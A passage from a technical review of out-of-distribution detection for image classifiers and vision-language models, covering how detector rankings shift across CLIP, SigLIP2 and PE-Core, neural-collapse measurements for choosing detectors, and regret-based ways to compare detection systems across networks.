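Most of the 17 datasets share one pool of OOD images, so the comparison largely isolates the effect of the ID data. But De la Jara and colleagues did not remove every OOD image that might show an ID class, and they describe these settings as stress tests. The datasets also differ in their number of class names, which can affect the ranking even when the images come from the same source. On random subsets of ImageNet's classes, the maximum logit fell further behind MCM as the number of classes grew.

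### Swapping only the model

The team then ran the five corpus-free detectors on CLIP and two newer models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, in 13 settings. One setting is an average over six styles of picture from DomainNet. The next table shows the seven settings where the best detector changes between models, with that detector's FPR95 in percent. DTD consists of textures, while Caltech-101 and Pascal VOC consist mainly of everyday objects.

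| ID dataset | CLIP | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | GL-MCM, 53.4 | MCM, 52.1 | GL-MCM, 48.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | GL-MCM, 30.2 | MCM, 19.2 | GL-MCM, 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum logit, 14.5 | Maximum logit, 8.0 | MCM, 8.8 |
| Caltech-101 | MSP, 32.6 | Maximum logit, 10.9 | Maximum logit, 12.4 |
| DTD | Maximum logit, 64.5 | GL-MCM, 54.0 | Maximum logit, 35.0 |
| Pascal VOC | GL-MCM, 37.2 | Maximum logit, 40.1 | GL-MCM, 34.7 |
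| DomainNet | Energy, 84.6 | MSP, 83.5 | Energy, 81.6 |

In the other six settings, the same detector wins on all three models. This is energy on EuroSAT and the maximum logit on CIFAR-100, MNIST, CUB-200 and datasets of food and pets. CLIP and PE-Core have the same winner in 11 of the 13 settings, while SigLIP2 shares a winner with each of them in only seven.

Chance explains few of these changes. When the team resampled the images, the same detector won more than 95% of the time in 33 of the 39 combinations of model and setting. The comparison is less reliable for GL-MCM, because each model provides region features differently. Without GL-MCM, the winner changes in five settings instead of seven, and no longer changes in either ImageNet setting.

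The detailed results also show how much worse detection gets when a detector chosen in one setting is reused in others. GL-MCM is best for ImageNet-1K on CLIP, but using it in the other 12 settings gives an FPR95 that is 12.9 points higher on average than that of the best detector in each setting, mostly because of EuroSAT and CUB-200. Picking the best detector for each dataset on CLIP and keeping those choices after changing the model gives a smaller average gap of 3.1 points on SigLIP2 and 1.8 on PE-Core. The gap can still be large for a single dataset. On Caltech-101, MSP is the best choice on CLIP but is 20 points worse than the maximum logit on PE-Core.

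### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals between datasets by what each score keeps from the similarities. Let m be the mean similarity over the K classes, and write ℓᵢ = m + δᵢ, so that the δᵢ add up to zero. As with MSP, only the differences between logits matter, because the factor exp(m/T) cancels:

MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(δᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(δⱼ/T)

If the δᵢ are small compared with T, exp(δᵢ/T) is roughly 1 + δᵢ/T, and the denominator is roughly K. This gives

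MCM(x) ≈ 1/K + (maxᵢ ℓᵢ − m) / (KT)

MCM therefore depends almost entirely on the maximum similarity minus the mean, which the team calls "sharpness". Replacing MCM with this difference changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on the main benchmarks. They call the maximum logit "level", the absolute strength of the best match. Energy at T = 1 is close to log K + m, where m is the mean similarity, so it mostly follows m.

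Suppose two images have similarities of (0.30, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.25, 0.15, 0.15) to three class names. Both have an MCM score of 0.356, but their maximum logits differ (0.30 and 0.25), as do their energy scores (1.333 and 1.283).

This loss of information matters on CUB-200, where the FPR95 is 23% for MCM and 2% for the maximum logit. A photograph of a bird probably matches all 200 species names fairly well, while a photograph of a chair matches none of them. Subtracting the mean removes the bird's high average match, which was the best evidence that the image showed a bird.

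On ImageNet-1K, sharpness separates ID from OOD images better. With 1,000 class names, an OOD photograph can easily match one moderately well, but an ID photograph usually matches one name much better than the rest. EuroSAT's satellite images match none of their class names sharply. On CLIP, MCM's AUROC there is 20%, far below random guessing, while energy reaches 96%.

The same reversal appeared in 2022, when Ming and colleagues tested MCM without the softmax, so that the score was the maximum logit. Average FPR95 rose from 42.7% to 69.1% on ImageNet-1K but fell from 1.7% to 0.1% on a dataset of cats and dogs. Because the softmax helped so much on the harder datasets, they concluded that it was necessary.

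Energy and the maximum logit are grouped as "level" scores, but the maximum logit equals the mean plus the sharpness, while energy at T = 1 contains almost none of the sharpness. This helps explain why energy does so much worse than the maximum logit on ImageNet-1K. The difference also depends on the scale of the similarities. If those in the example are multiplied by 100, the energy scores become almost exactly 30 and 25, the same as the maximum logits. In Ming and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, energy did better than zero-shot MCM when computed from a trained linear head on CLIP's image features, where logits are usually much more spread out.

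The algebra is the same for every model, so it alone can't explain why the best detector changes with the model. The models must differ in how well level and sharpness separate ID from OOD images. On CUB-200, MCM's FPR95 is 26.1% on CLIP, 21.2% on SigLIP2 and 4.9% on PE-Core, while the maximum logit's is at most 3% on all three. On MNIST, MCM's FPR95 rises from 31.5% on CLIP to 88.9% on SigLIP2, while the maximum logit's falls from 23.4% to 10.0%.

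The training loss may partly explain this. Half of CLIP's loss applies a softmax to each image's similarities, so adding a constant to all of them does not change that half. SigLIP2's loss has a separate term for each image-caption pair, which constrains the absolute values of the similarities more directly. This could favour the maximum logit on SigLIP2, but the study did not test it.

### Combining the evidence

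The team's remedy, the Complementary Evidence Guard, combines any detector with level and sharpness. It needs about 1,000 unlabelled ID images and no OOD images:

1. Compute the original detector's score, a level score and a sharpness score for each ID image. The last two use both the whole image and its regions.
2. For a new image, convert each of the three scores into a percentile among the ID images.
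3. Use the lowest of the three percentiles as the final score.

An image with percentiles of 60, 3 and 70 gets a final score of 3. Averaging would give it 44, and the one warning sign would have little effect.

On CLIP, the guard lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% and GL-MCM's from 38.1% to 28.8%. The gap between the best and worst of the five corpus-free detectors shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3, so the initial choice of detector mattered much less. Replacing level and sharpness with random noise raised MCM's FPR95 to 54.1%, which shows that taking a minimum alone does not produce the gain.

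These averages cover ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-200, the two CIFAR datasets and MNIST. The team developed the guard on smaller samples of the same five tasks. MNIST counts for a third of the average, although CLIP classifies only 38% of its digits correctly. Without MNIST, MCM still improves from 48.5% to 37.8%.

The wider comparison gives a less favourable picture. The next table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over the 13 settings.

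| Detector | CLIP, plain | CLIP, guarded | SigLIP2, plain | SigLIP2, guarded | PE-Core, plain | PE-Core, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 41.3 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.4 | 27.1 | 28.2 |
| GL-MCM | 44.8 | 33.5 | 48.5 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 30.4 |
| MCM | 48.2 | 34.9 | 47.4 | 38.8 | 36.1 | 29.5 |
| MSP | 57.2 | 35.0 | 59.8 | 39.4 | 48.1 | 31.5 |
| Energy | 63.3 | 32.7 | 56.4 | 34.8 | 58.8 | 32.5 |

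Every guarded detector beats every plain one on CLIP, but the plain maximum logit beats all five guarded detectors on SigLIP2 and PE-Core. The guard's advantage over a good simple score therefore does not transfer from CLIP to the other two models.

The guard worsens detection when one of its three scores is uninformative for a dataset. Some ID images then get misleadingly low percentiles, so the threshold has to drop to keep accepting 95% of ID images, which lets in more OOD images. The guard raises the maximum logit's FPR95 from 35.0% to 49.2% on DTD with PE-Core, and energy's FPR95 from 16.8% to 24.1% on EuroSAT with CLIP.

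De la Jara and colleagues later tested three detectors on nine checkpoints, three from each model family. The guard made results worse for 55 of the 135 combinations of detector, checkpoint and task, by up to 16 points. A softer version, which gives the original detector's percentile two thirds of the weight, limited the worst loss to 1 point. But it lowered MCM's average FPR95 by only 1.8 points, compared with 10.1 for the full guard. The team also chose the two-thirds weight after seeing where the full guard failed.

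### Architecture, training data or resolution?

The main comparison can't isolate the cause of disagreements between its three models. All three use a base-size ViT with 16-pixel patches, so the comparison provides little evidence about architecture. They differ in training data and training method, and SigLIP2 also takes images 512 pixels wide, compared with 224 for the other two. Any of these differences could explain why SigLIP2's results disagree most often.

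The maximum logit's lead may be more general. In the test with nine checkpoints, the maximum logit had a lower average FPR95 than MCM and GL-MCM in each of the three families. But the published results are family averages, so they don't show whether it led on every checkpoint.

Other studies test a wider range of encoders but usually only one detector, so they can measure how much results vary but not whether detector rankings change. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) ran MCM on 84 zero-shot CLIP models and found that the source of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Among models trained on data from the same source, the more accurate ones usually detected better. But at equal accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's own image-caption collection did better on three OOD sets than models trained on LAION, a public collection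 from the web.

*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared six encoders using a version of MCM with extra phrases for OOD content. In two of the comparisons, the encoders differ in little more than one factor. The table gives FPR95 in percent with ImageNet-1K as ID data.

| Encoder | Training data | iNaturalist | Places | Textures | Average of four sets |
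|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 24.1 | 44.5 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 23.8 | 29.8 | 47.4 | 32.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION | 18.3 | 33.1 | 55.4 | 36.3 |

Changing either the architecture or the training data moves the average by about 3.4 points. In both comparisons, the better encoder depends on the OOD set. The ResNet-50 is 15 points worse than the ViT on Places but 8 points better on Textures. The LAION model is better than the OpenAI model on iNaturalist but worse on the other sets.

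Ming and colleagues' 2022 results give limited evidence that rankings transfer between CLIP models of different sizes. On both the base-size and the large CLIP, energy with a trained head had the lowest average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K, followed by zero-shot MCM and then MSP with a trained head. The order was less stable on individual OOD sets. On Textures, MCM was 7 points better than MSP on the base-size model but slightly worse on the large one.

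Recent work still relies heavily on CLIP and ImageNet. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests its method on several CLIP architectures, but with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset. *CLASP* (2026) compares detectors on several vision-language models using medical images, including chest X-rays and brain scans. Its method is competitive overall, but other detectors beat it on some models or kinds of OOD image.

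A more direct test would run all seven detectors on matched encoders like those in the last table, using several ID datasets and a fixed image resolution. Comparing the two ViTs would show how much training data alone changes the ranking, and comparing the two OpenAI models would show how much architecture alone changes it.

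## Can measurements of a network predict which detector will suit it?

Measurements of a network's features and weights can narrow the choice of detector, but so far only when the network closely resembles those used to fit the prediction rule. A rule fitted on one convolutional architecture worked on another trained on the same datasets, but on ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers, its shortlist of detectors was about as good as a random one.

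An operator without OOD images can still measure the network itself. Krumpl and colleagues found that features differ between training recipes. If those differences follow a regular pattern, a few measurements might predict which detector to use.

### Neural collapse in a two-class picture

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern called neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class tend to cluster tightly around their mean. The class means tend to spread out evenly, and each class's weights in the linear head tend to point the same way as its mean. Networks show this pattern to different degrees.

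Suppose a network has two features and two classes. Class A's images have features around (2, 0), and class B's have features around (−2, 0). Along the line through the class means, the means have a variance of 4. If the variance within each class is 1 along that line, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 0.25. If the variance within each class shrinks to 0.04, the ratio falls to 0.01. With more classes, the measure adds up these ratios over every direction in which the class means differ.

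The angles between class means, measured from the average of those means, are informative only with three or more classes, because two means always lie on opposite sides of their midpoint. Three evenly spaced means are 120° apart. With C classes, the widest equal spacing gives every pair of means a cosine of −1/(C − 1). For 100 classes this is about −0.01, so each pair is almost at a right angle.

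Alignment concerns the linear head. The weights (1, 0) for class A and (−1, 0) for class B point the same way as the class means. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) classify both clusters just as well, but they are 45° away from the means. The usual measure of misalignment is

2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between the weights and the means, with each set strung together into one long vector. The result is 0 for perfect alignment, 0.59 at 45° and 2 at a right angle.

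A detector called class-typical matching (CTM) shows why alignment matters. In the version discussed here, it takes the highest cosine between the feature vector and any class's weights:

CTM(x) = maxₖ wₖ·h / (‖wₖ‖ ‖h‖)

Suppose an OOD image has the features (20, 20), and a typical ID image from class A has the features (2, 0). With the aligned weights, CTM ranks them correctly, scoring the OOD image 0.71 and the ID image 1. The maximum logit ranks them incorrectly, because it is 20 for the OOD image and 2 for the ID image. With the turned weights, the network is just as accurate, but CTM also ranks the images incorrectly, scoring the OOD image 1 and the ID image 0.71.

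### Which detectors lead on which network

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested whether such measurements predict how detectors rank. The study, first posted in November 2025, has since been extended to 22 detectors. Half of them use only or mainly the logits or probabilities, and the other half rely on the penultimate features.

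The main networks were 280 VGG-13s trained from scratch and 40 pretrained ViTs that had been fine-tuned. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 regrouped into 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. The VGG-13s came from three training methods:

- ConfidNet trains an ordinary classifier, then adds a separate module that estimates its confidence.
- The DeVries method lets the network see part of the correct answer during training, at a cost.
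- Deep Gamblers adds an "abstain" output to the classes.

The team sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, for example, CIFAR-100 is near, house numbers are mid, and textures are far.

Their main measure was AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. The calculation accepts inputs one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and at each step counts the accepted inputs that the detector should have rejected, as a share of all inputs. AUGRC is the average of this share over the whole process, so lower is better. The team left out misclassified ID images so that flagging them would not improve a detector's result.

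The next table lists the detectors that were most often in the top group, meaning the highest-ranked detectors with no statistically significant difference between them.

| Network | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | CTM, fDBD, energy | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide |
| Fine-tuned ViT | No consistent leader | Kernel PCA | pNML, ViM, Residual |

Kernel PCA learns a curved surface that holds most of the ID features and measures an input's distance from it. Residual uses only the feature-space part of ViM. The pNML score estimates how much the prediction could change if the last layer were refitted to the input under each possible label.

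On VGG-13, scores based on angles and class boundaries therefore overtake logit-based scores as the OOD images become less familiar. The team attributes this to far-OOD images that can have unusually long feature vectors, which inflate the logits but not the cosines. On the ViTs, detectors that measure what lies outside the main ID directions do better. Misalignment is also much greater on the ViTs, where the averages for each dataset range from 0.85 to 1.27 (angles of about 55° to 69°), compared with 0.03 to 0.13 (about 10° to 21°) on VGG-13.

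Only the ViTs had been pretrained, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture. The leading groups are also less distinct than they appear in the table, because the team did not correct for the large number of pairwise tests. With a standard correction, the average group grows from 2.8 detectors to 5.0, and CTM joins the near-OOD group in 10 of the 12 VGG-13 settings instead of 6. This makes the difference between the near-OOD and far-OOD results less clear.

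Mahalanobis++ beat plain Mahalanobis distance in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons and 61% of the ViT ones, but it rarely reached a leading group. On ImageNet models, it was the best detector in 34% of cases, more often than any other.

### Do similar networks rank detectors similarly?

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier took eight measurements of each network. One is the ratio of spread within classes to spread between them, and another is the misalignment between the class means and the weights. The other six are three measurements taken separately on the class means and on the weights: how much their lengths vary, how much the angles between them vary, and how far those angles are from the widest equal spacing.

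They then used a Mantel test. For every pair of networks, it calculates how much the eight measurements differ and how much the detector rankings differ, then correlates the two sets of differences. A high correlation means that detectors tend to rank in a similar order on networks with similar geometry. Because each network appears in many pairs, an ordinary significance test would overstate the correlation's significance. The Mantel test instead shuffles the networks, here 9,999 times, and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as strong.

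The correlation was 0.63 for the ConfidNet VGG-13s, 0.62 for the DeVries ones, 0.37 for the Deep Gamblers ones and 0.70 for the ViTs. All four are unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.002).

Better-trained networks might have both tighter clusters and different rankings, which would produce a correlation even if geometry had no effect on the rankings. The team therefore repeated the test after removing the part of the differences that ID performance could explain. The correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.59 but remained significant in all four groups.

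The ID dataset could also explain the correlation. In three of the four groups, the best single measure was how far the angles between the classifier's weights are from the widest equal spacing. On VGG-13, this measure is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 0.07 for CIFAR-100, which has 100, so it partly reflects which dataset was used. When the team controlled for both dataset and performance, the correlation remained significant in three of the four groups.

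### From eight measurements to a shortlist

A correlation doesn't tell an operator which detector to install, so the team built a predictor:

1. Take the eight measurements on the VGG-13 networks.
2. Use OOD test images to find the leading group of detectors for each VGG-13 configuration.
3. For each of the 22 detectors, fit a logistic regression that estimates, from the eight measurements alone, how likely the detector is to belong to the leading group.
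4. Take the same measurements on a new network, using only its weights and ID images.
5. Put every detector that the regressions predict to be competitive on a shortlist.

All the OOD results come from the VGG-13 networks, so no OOD images are needed for the new network. The new network gets one shortlist for all kinds of shift, because an operator can't know in advance how unfamiliar the inputs will be. Extracting the data for these measurements from a network took about two minutes per dataset, or five for TinyImageNet.

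The team tested the predictor on 56 ResNet-18s, trained with the same three methods on the same four ID datasets. The shortlists averaged just over eight detectors. The table shows average regret, which is how much worse a choice does, in AUGRC units, than the best of the 22 detectors on the same network. CTM was the best single detector to use everywhere.

| Shift | Always CTM | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
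|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

Compared with always using CTM, the predicted shortlist cuts regret by 55% for near shifts, 75% for mid shifts and 80% for far shifts. But this comparison favours the shortlist, because it is scored by the best of its roughly eight detectors. Random shortlists of the same size also beat CTM, by a little over half as much for near and far shifts and about four fifths as much for mid shifts. A fairer comparison is with these random shortlists (the last two columns). Using the measurements to choose the shortlist, rather than choosing at random, cuts regret by 36% for near and mid shifts and by 65% for far shifts.

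That is still a real gain, and it was statistically significant for all three kinds of shift. However, an operator has to pick one detector from the shortlist, or combine several, without OOD images to guide the decision. The regret of that choice could be much higher than the figures in the table.

The results were also weaker when the team limited the choice to one type of detector. Among feature-based detectors, the predicted shortlist did slightly worse than CTM alone at near shifts (1.76 compared with 1.58). Among logit-based detectors, the predicted shortlist beat the best single detector at every level of shift, but random shortlists did at least as well.

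### What does the rule pick up?

In the regressions, CTM tends to do better when the clusters are tight and the weights align with the class means, and fDBD does better when the weights and means differ. This makes sense because CTM treats the weights as typical examples of the classes, while fDBD uses them only to locate the boundaries between classes.

The measurements for individual datasets fit this account less well. CTM does best on VGG-13s trained on TinyImageNet, which the team attributes to tight clusters and good alignment. But misalignment is also 0.032 on CIFAR-10, the same as on TinyImageNet, and there energy, the maximum logit and NNGuide do best.

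Whether TinyImageNet's clusters are unusually tight depends on how the measure is scaled. The team divides the total ratio by the square of the number of classes, which gives 0.0021 for TinyImageNet and 0.0081 for CIFAR-10, where lower values mean tighter clusters. The original definition divides by the number of classes only once. Because TinyImageNet has 200 classes and CIFAR-10 has 10, the values become 0.42 and 0.08, and CIFAR-10 has the tighter clusters. The link between geometry and rankings holds with either scaling, but the size of the predictor's gain changes.

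### Where the prediction fails

On 47 ImageNet models and on the fine-tuned ViTs, the predictor's shortlists had about the same regret as random shortlists of the same size. On self-supervised networks, whose encoders had learned without labels, the predictor failed at far shifts. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that, in their data, the measurements select detectors well only between closely related families of convolutional networks.

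These failures affect most of the networks an engineer would now want to use. They also affect ImageNet models, where choosing a detector is hardest because rankings vary so much from one model to the next.

One possible cause is that a rule fitted on VGG-13s has to extrapolate to the ViTs, where the smallest average misalignment is more than six times the largest on the VGG-13s. But extrapolation can't be the whole explanation, because fitting the rule on ViTs trained on other datasets didn't solve the problem.

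The failure is surprising because the ViTs had the strongest correlation between geometry and rankings. The small number of datasets could explain both the correlation and the failure. If each of the four datasets produces its own geometry and its own ranking, the two will be correlated across the 40 ViTs, but a rule fitted on three of the datasets may predict rankings poorly on the fourth. The successful test on ResNet-18 avoided this problem because it used the same four datasets as the VGG-13s. Testing the rule on convolutional networks trained on a new dataset would show how much its accuracy depends on having been fitted to networks trained on the same dataset.

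### Choosing from past results instead

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MetaOOD*, select a detector without measuring the network's geometry. They assume that a detector will do well on a new dataset if it did well on similar ones. A language model turns short written descriptions of the ID data, the OOD data and each detector into vectors. For example, the description of CIFAR-10 lists its ten kinds of object and gives the image size. They train a set of decision trees to predict each detector's performance from these vectors, then choose the detector with the best predicted performance.

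The team trained MetaOOD on past results with CIFAR-10 as ID data and tested it on 24 other pairs of ID and OOD datasets, with 11 detectors to choose from. Its choices had a better average rank than those of 11 other approaches, including random selection and always using MSP. Another of these approaches gave the descriptions to GPT-4o mini, which consistently picked OpenMax, the best detector overall. A fixed choice was therefore a strong competitor here too, but MetaOOD still did significantly better (p = 0.018).

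MetaOOD can't account for the differences between networks that matter most here. Two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes have the same dataset descriptions, so MetaOOD would recommend the same detector for both, even if the detector rankings on one were the reverse of those on the other. It also needs a description of the expected OOD data, which the geometric predictor does not need. An earlier version of MetaOOD used image statistics and the network's softmax outputs instead of written descriptions, so its recommendations could differ between networks, but it selected worse detectors. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on having past results from similar data, and they would like a future version to be able to output "I do not know".

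### Adapting the detector to the network

Measurements of the features can also help adapt a detector. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier tested projection filtering, which keeps only the directions in which the ID features vary most. If P contains these directions and μ is the mean feature vector, the filtered features are

ĥ = PPᵀ(h − μ) + μ

If the mean is (1, 0) and ID features vary almost entirely in the first direction, filtering changes an input's features from (3, 0.5) to (3, 0). The detector then computes its score from the filtered vector. Global filtering uses the main directions of the whole training set, while class-predicted filtering uses those of the class that the network predicts.

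On VGG-13, global filtering improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, by an average of 24.1 AUGRC units, far more than any regret in the table above. It also improved CTM in 70 of 88 comparisons, but by only 0.34 units. Class-predicted filtering made CTM worse in 73 of the 88. On the ViTs, class-predicted filtering improved the gradient-based detector GradNorm in 25 of 32 comparisons and put it in four leading groups instead of one.

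The team suggests that a single set of directions is enough for the strongly collapsed VGG-13s, while class-specific filtering is better at removing the variation that the ViTs keep from pretraining. This explanation is exploratory. A large gain also doesn't always change which detectors lead. Even after filtering, Mahalanobis distance did not reach any leading group on VGG-13.

### Changing collapse on purpose

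Correlations can't show whether geometry causes the differences in ranking. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical networks with different degrees of neural collapse, then checking whether the leading detectors change as predicted. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) provides methods for controlling collapse that such a test could use.

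To strengthen collapse, they insert a small block of layers, called a projector, between the encoder and the linear head. They fix its weights in an evenly spaced arrangement and scale its output vectors to length one. To weaken collapse in the encoder, they add a penalty during training that pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch:

penalty = −(α/N) Σₙ log dₙ

N is the number of images in the batch, dₙ is the distance from image n's vector to its nearest neighbour after scaling the vectors to length one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows without limit as two vectors approach each other, so the classes can't shrink to single points.

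The next table shows results for VGG-17 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. A lower spread ratio means stronger collapse. FPR95 is computed with the energy score and averaged over eight OOD sets.

| Projector | Spread ratio | ID error (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | 0.498 | 15.1 | 74.0 |
| Fixed, without scaling to length one | 0.579 | 12.7 | 68.9 |
| Fixed | 0.393 | 12.6 | 65.1 |
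| Fixed, one layer instead of two | 0.375 | 12.9 | 87.4 |
| Fixed, wider | 0.320 | 13.5 | 69.7 |

Fixing the projector lowers both the spread ratio and FPR95, which supports the team's view that collapse helps detection. But it also lowers the ID error by 2.5 points, so better classification could explain some of the improvement in detection. The one-layer projector has slightly tighter clusters than the standard one, yet its FPR95 is 22 points higher. On a small ViT, the full method lowered FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2% even though the spread ratio rose from 2.47 to 2.75. The spread ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to how well the energy score will work.

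Harun and colleagues tested only the energy score, so their results can't show whether collapse changes the ranking of detectors. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier list that test as future work. It would need to vary alignment separately from spread, keep the data, architecture and accuracy as constant as possible, and run all 22 detectors on every network. If alignment determines whether CTM works, CTM should overtake fDBD as the weights become more aligned with the class means.

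## How should detectors be compared if results depend on the network?

Researchers should compare whole detection systems and publish results for each network alongside any average. A system consists of an architecture, its exact weights, the image preprocessing, a detector, the detector's settings and a threshold. Changing any of these can change which images the system accepts.

### Why the detector's name is not enough

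Two papers from 2026 report results for "ResNet-50" on ImageNet with OpenOOD's test sets. Kim and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 90.2% for SCALE, 83.7% for energy and 66.6% for Mahalanobis distance. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, measured 69.0%, 41.7% and 89.8% for the same three detectors. Mahalanobis distance is the worst in one paper and the best in the other. Krumpl and colleagues also included an "extreme" category of OOD images, which may explain part of the gap. Different weights are another likely cause, because PyTorch alone distributes two sets for ResNet-50, and detectors behave very differently on them.

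Whether a change in training improves detection can also depend on the detector, so a result from one detector may not hold for another. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with RegMixup, which adds blended images to the ordinary ones. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 83.3% to 84.1% with MSP but fell from 82.4% to 79.4% with ASH.

AUROC and FPR95 do not show whether a threshold chosen for one network will work on another, because AUROC needs no threshold and FPR95 uses a new one for every network. Suppose a threshold of 12 on the maximum logit accepts 95% of ID images on an old network. A replacement trained with label smoothing might give most ID images a maximum logit between 6 and 10. Its AUROC could be just as high, but an operator who kept the old threshold would reject almost every image.

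The evidence suggests that a detector's advantage depends on the network, so researchers can't evaluate networks and detectors separately. Across the 56 ResNet-50s discussed earlier, the pairing of network and detector explained more of the variance in AUROC than the two did separately.

### Best here, best on average, or never far from best

A paper that recommends a detector may be making any of three claims:

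- The detector is the best on one particular network.
- It has the best average over a stated set of networks.
- It is never far from the best on any network in the set.

Regret, this time in FPR95, helps to tell them apart. For detector d on network n, it is

regret(d, n) = FPR95(d, n) − the lowest FPR95 of any candidate on n

For example, among the ten existing detectors that Zhao and colleagues ran on eight ImageNet networks, ASH-S has the lowest FPR95 on ResNet-50, 34.7%, so its regret there is zero. On ViT-B/16, ASH-S accepts 99.5% of the OOD images, while ODIN, the best of the ten, accepts 69.2%, so the regret of ASH-S is about 30 points. MSP has the opposite pattern, with a regret of 34.6 points on ResNet-50 and 0.6 on ViT-B/16.

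The next table gives mean FPR95 in percent over the eight networks and regret in percentage points. Swin-S and Mixer-B are the smaller Swin and the smaller MLP-Mixer.

| Detector | Mean FPR95 | Regret, ResNet-50 | Regret, ViT-B/16 | Largest regret | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN (maximum logit) | 66.3 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 26.9 | ResNet-50 |
| DICE | 66.6 | 10.6 | 20.4 | 20.8 | Swin-S |
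| ReAct | 69.2 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 33.0 | Mixer-B |
| MSP | 69.9 | 34.6 | 0.6 | 34.6 | ResNet-50 |
| BFAct | 73.0 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 38.9 | Mixer-B |
| Energy | 73.7 | 26.3 | 4.7 | 30.7 | Mixer-B |
| ASH-B | 77.7 | 1.3 | 25.6 | 42.4 | Mixer-B |
| ASH-S | 84.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 | 41.1 | Swin-S |
| VRA-P | 85.4 | 3.3 | 29.1 | 42.3 | Mixer-B |
| ASH-P | 88.5 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 41.1 | Mixer-B |

ASH-S is the right choice for an engineer who will only use this ResNet-50. ODIN has the best average, which matters to someone who runs all eight networks equally often. DICE has the smallest worst-case regret, which matters to someone who must choose a detector before knowing the network. Even DICE can be almost 21 points worse than the best candidate, so none of the ten is always close to the best.

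Choosing the best of the ten detectors separately for each network would give a mean FPR95 of 57.9%, which is 8.4 points lower than ODIN's. No rule for choosing among these detectors could lower the mean further on these networks. An operator would need OOD results for each network to be sure of getting the full improvement.

Regret has two limitations. It depends on the list of candidates, so adding a strong detector raises the regret of the others. It also measures only relative performance. ODIN has zero regret on ViT-B/16 but still accepts 69.2% of the OOD images there. A paper that reports regret should report the error rates too.

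### What would count against the system argument?

If one detector had small regret on every network, that would be strong evidence that the choice of detector doesn't need to depend on the network. The test is meaningful only if researchers set the threshold for small regret in advance, such as 5 points of FPR95, and include networks on which the detector might fail.

Kim and colleagues report results for 19 detectors on ten ImageNet networks. One recent detector, CADRef, comes close to the best detector on most of the networks. It compares an image's features with the training averages for the image's predicted class, treating features that raise the predicted logit separately from those that lower it. Its regret averages 3.5 points and is below 3 points on eight of the ten. On EfficientNet-B1, however, it accepts 76.3% of the OOD images, almost 19 points more than the best detector.

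The team's own detector has a higher average regret, at 4.6 points, but its largest regret is smaller, at 14.3 points on ViT-B/16. Either detector could count as the more reliable one, depending on whether reliability means a low average regret or a low worst-case regret. Neither would pass a test that limits regret to 5 points on every network.

Even if a detector passed such a test, the operator would have to recalculate its threshold and any stored feature statistics whenever the network's weights changed.

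### The choice of networks can decide the winner

Averaging a detector's results across networks treats the tested networks as a sample of the networks people use, but researchers usually choose which networks to test for convenience. In Zhao and colleagues' results, four different detectors can rank first, depending on which networks the average includes and how it weights them.

| Networks in the average | Lowest mean FPR95 |
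|---|---|
| Two convolutional networks | ASH-S, 39.3% |
| Two convolutional networks and four transformers | ReAct, 62.5% |
| All eight, weighted equally | ODIN, 66.3% |
| All eight, with equal weight for convolutional networks, transformers and Mixers | DICE, 62.2% |

Every figure comes from the same experiment. Leaving out the two Mixers helps ReAct, because it accepts about 90% of the OOD images on each. Giving the three families equal weight helps DICE, because its four highest error rates are on the transformers, whose weight in the average falls from half to a third.

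No weighting is correct for every purpose. A manufacturer that uses only convolutional networks has no reason to care about Mixers, while a software library should cover the networks its users download. Authors can avoid appearing to choose a favourable average by fixing the list of networks and their weights in the average before running the detectors. They should also publish the result for each network so that readers can calculate the average that matters to them.

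### Ranks, ties and repeated runs

An average of FPR95 can depend heavily on a few very large failures. Ranks limit their influence, and the Friedman test checks whether differences in mean rank are larger than chance would normally produce. The detectors receive ranks from 1 to k on each of N networks. If R̄ⱼ is the mean rank of detector j, the test statistic is

Q = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · Σⱼ (R̄ⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

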